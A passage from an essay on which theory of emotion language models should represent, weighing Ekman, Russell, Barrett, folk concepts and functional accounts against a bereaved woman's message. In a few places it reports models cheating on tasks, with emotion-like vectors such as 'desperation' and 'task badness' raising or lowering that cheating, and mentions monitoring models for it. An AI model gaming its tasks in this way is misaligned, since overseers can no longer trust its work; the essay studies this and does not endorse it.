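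The main weakness of matching one theory is that the theory may have good support for one kind of emotion and fail for another. Ekman's theory does better with a sudden fright than with the grieving woman's message. According to Scarantino, Ekman doesn't consider grief an emotion but an "emotional plot", which lasts longer than sadness and specifies that someone has died. A model that matched Ekman's theory would represent the woman as sad and treat the rest as circumstances. Scarantino objects that excluding grief in this way protects the theory from evidence, because Ekman can declare that any case that doesn't fit isn't really an emotion.

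A defender could reply that the model should follow the best theory of each narrower kind. That is sensible advice for scientists, but they haven't agreed on a list of these kinds for developers to use. Even a complete science of grief wouldn't show what the woman meant by her word.

### Match what the theories share

Developers could avoid the dispute by requiring a model to match only what most theorists accept, chiefly valence and arousal. Some researchers who build emotion software already prefer these scales. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (Larsen, Das and colleagues, 2026) argues that category labels hide nuance, and that continuous dimensions would make the software more useful and less uncertain. *ESC* (2026) describes a method that adds emotional context to a model's prompts to help it correct its own answers. The method uses dimensions partly because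 a fixed list of emotions might not cover the whole range of feeling. Neither paper covers how a model should represent emotion internally, but the same reasons apply. Cultures also agree more about valence than about any other aspect of emotion.

Theorists agree less than they seem to. Russell and Barrett disagree about the role valence and arousal play in emotion, and Ekman gave up the idea that pleasantness alone could distinguish emotions. In a 2009 paper, Scarantino examined Barrett's evidence and concluded that the case for treating core affect as a natural kind is no stronger than the case for fear or anger.

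The two scales also don't measure whether the woman blames herself, which matters most in her message. Grief and regret are both unpleasant, so a model could place her word correctly on Russell's plane and still send the wrong reply.

A minimum of valence and arousal, to which a model adds whatever else it needs, would rule out very little. A model that couldn't tell pleasant from unpleasant would fail its users, but the models whose vectors researchers have compared with people's ratings already track valence well. Arousal would be a harder test, but the theories don't specify how closely a model must track it.

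### Match the people who use the words

Scarantino separates two projects that he thinks emotion researchers have confused. The "Folk Emotion Project" describes how ordinary people use words such as "anger". The "Scientific Emotion Project" looks for categories that support reliable predictions, and may have to change the ordinary ones. He argues that one definition can't serve both projects. A chat assistant mostly needs the folk definition, because its users describe emotions in ordinary words.

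Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, favour Beverley Fehr and James Russell's account of these everyday concepts, in which each concept is a typical script of causes, beliefs, bodily reactions, expressions, actions and consequences. An event counts as anger if it resembles the anger script closely enough. On this approach, the model should learn the script for the woman's Persian word instead of translating the word into English and using the English script.

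Some AI researchers are moving in this direction. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) is about "open-vocabulary" emotion recognition, in which a model can answer with any emotion word instead of choosing from a fixed list. Parks and colleagues, whose work the company Inflection AI funded, want makers of emotional intelligence tests to either adapt the questions to each culture or report results separately for different languages and norms.

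However, Persian speakers don't all use a word in the same way. Researchers on "pluralistic alignment", which means designing AI systems to serve people with different values and perspectives, have studied this kind of problem. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question.
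- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully answers from a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 100 Persian speakers read the woman's message, and 60 think she meant grief, 30 both grief and regret, and 10 only regret. A distributionally pluralistic model would treat her as merely regretful in one conversation out of ten. That would be useful for simulating a survey, but it's a bad way to answer a bereaved person. Steering the model to "a Persian speaker" doesn't determine which of the 100 to imitate, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can turn a group into a stereotype. An Overton reply would be better if it left room for both feelings. The assistant could say it was sorry about her father and ask whether she wished anything had gone differently.

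Ordinary concepts can also lead people to the wrong explanation. The Tahitian man Levy interviewed attributed his state to illness after his partner and child left. A model that adopted his concept might send him to a doctor without mentioning his family. But a model can understand how someone uses a word without accepting every belief that goes with it. It could take his tiredness seriously and add that many people feel exhausted after a separation.

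This answer works best in conversation, where the speaker can correct misunderstandings. It helps developers much less in interpreting the model's own states, since everyday concepts did not develop to describe language models.

### Use a different theory for each purpose

Griffiths argues that a category can be natural for one purpose and useless for another. A biologist can infer almost nothing about an animal's anatomy from the category "domestic pet", which includes both goldfish and dogs, but it might be a good category in a theory of domestication. By the same reasoning, a developer might use speakers' own emotion concepts in conversation, valence and arousal to survey millions of messages, and separate emotions to monitor a model for cheating.

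Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, similarly recommends that developers of software that detects emotion in text consider which formulation of emotion suits their task. He distinguishes several tasks that share one name: working out what a writer feels, what she is trying to convey, what a reader thinks she feels, and how emotional her language is. For the woman's message, the assistant needs to do the first two. A company that counts how many customers sound unhappy may need only the last.

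If developers can choose a theory for each purpose, they can choose the one that gives the most convenient result. In a welfare assessment, for instance, a company could report that a model's valence was only slightly negative and leave out that the state was desperation. Results are also hard to compare between companies that use different vocabularies. The same network also serves all these purposes, and its developers can't swap its representation of grief each time the task changes.

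Developers can measure the same activations in the terms of several theories, so the technical difficulty is less serious than it seems. To guard against choosing a theory for convenience, a developer could announce its choice before taking the measurements, then also report results for the same activations under a rival theory. The extra analysis would take little compute compared with training the model.

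### Use no human theory

Developers could also describe a model's states by what causes them and what they do, without asking which human emotion they match. Anthropic's term "functional emotions" partly does this, since it refers to expression and behaviour. Parks and colleagues evaluate AI by competencies such as sensing emotional cues, explaining them and responding safely. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) go furthest in *Artificial Emotion*, suggesting that a model could develop its own classification of emotional states from patterns in its activations, including states that people have no word for. One of their examples is the particular uncertainty that comes just before a breakthrough in reasoning.

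The case for matching no theory is strong when researchers are studying the model itself, which has no body and writes the parts of many characters. Looking only for human emotions may miss states that matter more. In one Qwen model, for instance, subtracting the "task badness" direction reduced cheating more than subtracting the desperation direction did.

But human emotion words are hard to avoid. Claude's vectors come from stories about English emotion words, and Li and colleagues describe their new states as kinds of "uncertainty" and "restlessness". Readers bring assumptions to these words. Someone who reads that a model is desperate may suppose that it is suffering or that comfort would help, although the experiments showed only that a vector made it cheat more often.

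Griffiths explains why a shared function doesn't justify assuming a shared mechanism. Rats and humans inherited fear from a common ancestor, so findings about the mechanism in rats often hold for humans. Fear in an octopus may do the same job, but it evolved separately and probably works differently, just as bat and bird wings differ in structure. A language model learned its fear representation from human writing but didn't inherit it from an ancestor it shares with humans, so a similar effect on behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

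Griffiths also accepts that categories based on function can support useful generalizations about how animals deal with their surroundings. Generalizations of this kind are often all a developer needs, for example to predict when a model will cheat.

A functional description doesn't cover how the model should understand the bereaved woman's feelings, which are human. Developers might therefore use speakers' emotion concepts for users' feelings and functional descriptions for the model's own states. But Claude represents both with nearly the same vectors, so training that changed how it represents a user's grief could also change the states that influence its own behaviour.

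### Stating a theory and embodying one

If a user asked whether grief is a basic emotion, the assistant could explain that scientists disagree. Sorensen and colleagues call a reply Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if many people would agree with it. By that test, the reply should include Ekman's, Russell's and Barrett's views. It needn't include the claim that each emotion has its own brain region, since Lindquist and colleagues found good evidence against it. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that listing several views can create a false balance, and they suggest saying how much support each one has.

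A model can therefore state all three theories, but it must represent grief in some particular way. To predict text about grief, a network needs activations that differ from those for other subjects, and these will be at some distance from its activations for regret. If developers don't choose an arrangement, the training text determines it, which may explain the English influence that Havaldar and colleagues found in a multilingual model.

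A model's statements about emotion are also poor evidence of how it represents emotion. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks models to rate valence and arousal, and warns that a two-dimensional pattern in the ratings doesn't establish a matching representation inside the model. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar gap between output and process when models make decisions for organizations. In one domain, models made about equally accurate decisions but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organization's.

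An assistant could summarize Barrett's theory well while treating every case of guilt as nearly the same, which is roughly how the models in *Too Categorical to be Human* rated guilt. A user can also get an assistant to answer as Ekman would, but this needn't rearrange its emotion vectors. To find out which theory a model embodies, researchers have to examine its activations and how it handles many individual cases.

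### What a wrong choice costs and who should make it

A wrong choice could change how people understand their own feelings. Mohammad argues that a system that recognizes only some ways of expressing emotion leads its users to see those ways as normal. Stark and Hoey (2019) make a related argument in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems*, that people may adjust their attitudes to fit how a system that models emotional expression describes them. If the assistant always answers the woman as though she had only grief, she may stop mentioning the regret. One misreading does little harm, but a widely used model could repeat it in many conversations. Nobody has measured this effect for chat assistants, so it is only a plausible risk.

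A developer can easily rewrite a model's instructions about how to discuss emotion science, or replace a set of probes without touching the model. The representations themselves are much harder to change, because they come largely from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same probes to compare emotion readings from Claude before and after post-training. The readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Because the probes were the same, the researchers couldn't tell whether the directions themselves had moved, but the result suggests that post-training adjusts the emotional structure rather than replacing it.

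Developers could choose different pretraining text for a new model. But if many people had by then learned to describe their feelings in an assistant's terms, some of that text would contain the same categories, so retraining wouldn't fully undo the original choice.

In practice, AI companies make these decisions. Stark and Hoey worry that software which interprets emotion will move the norms that guide people's decisions closer to the values of technology firms. Emotion scientists have more expertise, but they disagree, partly about what would count as an answer, so someone would still have to choose which scientists should judge. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whose judgements define success, which could be a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. For emotion words, the obvious choice is the people who speak the language,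 but their judgements can't settle whether grief is a basic emotion, because they have no special authority over what happens in the brain.

Parks and colleagues recommend that test makers involve experts in psychology, clinical work and ethics, and publish their data and scoring methods so that others can check for cultural bias. Developers could do the same for emotion representations by publishing the word list, the languages and the people who supplied the labels. A Persian speaker could then point out that the list separates grief from regret. During a conversation, the assistant can ask the woman what she meant, since she is the best judge of that.
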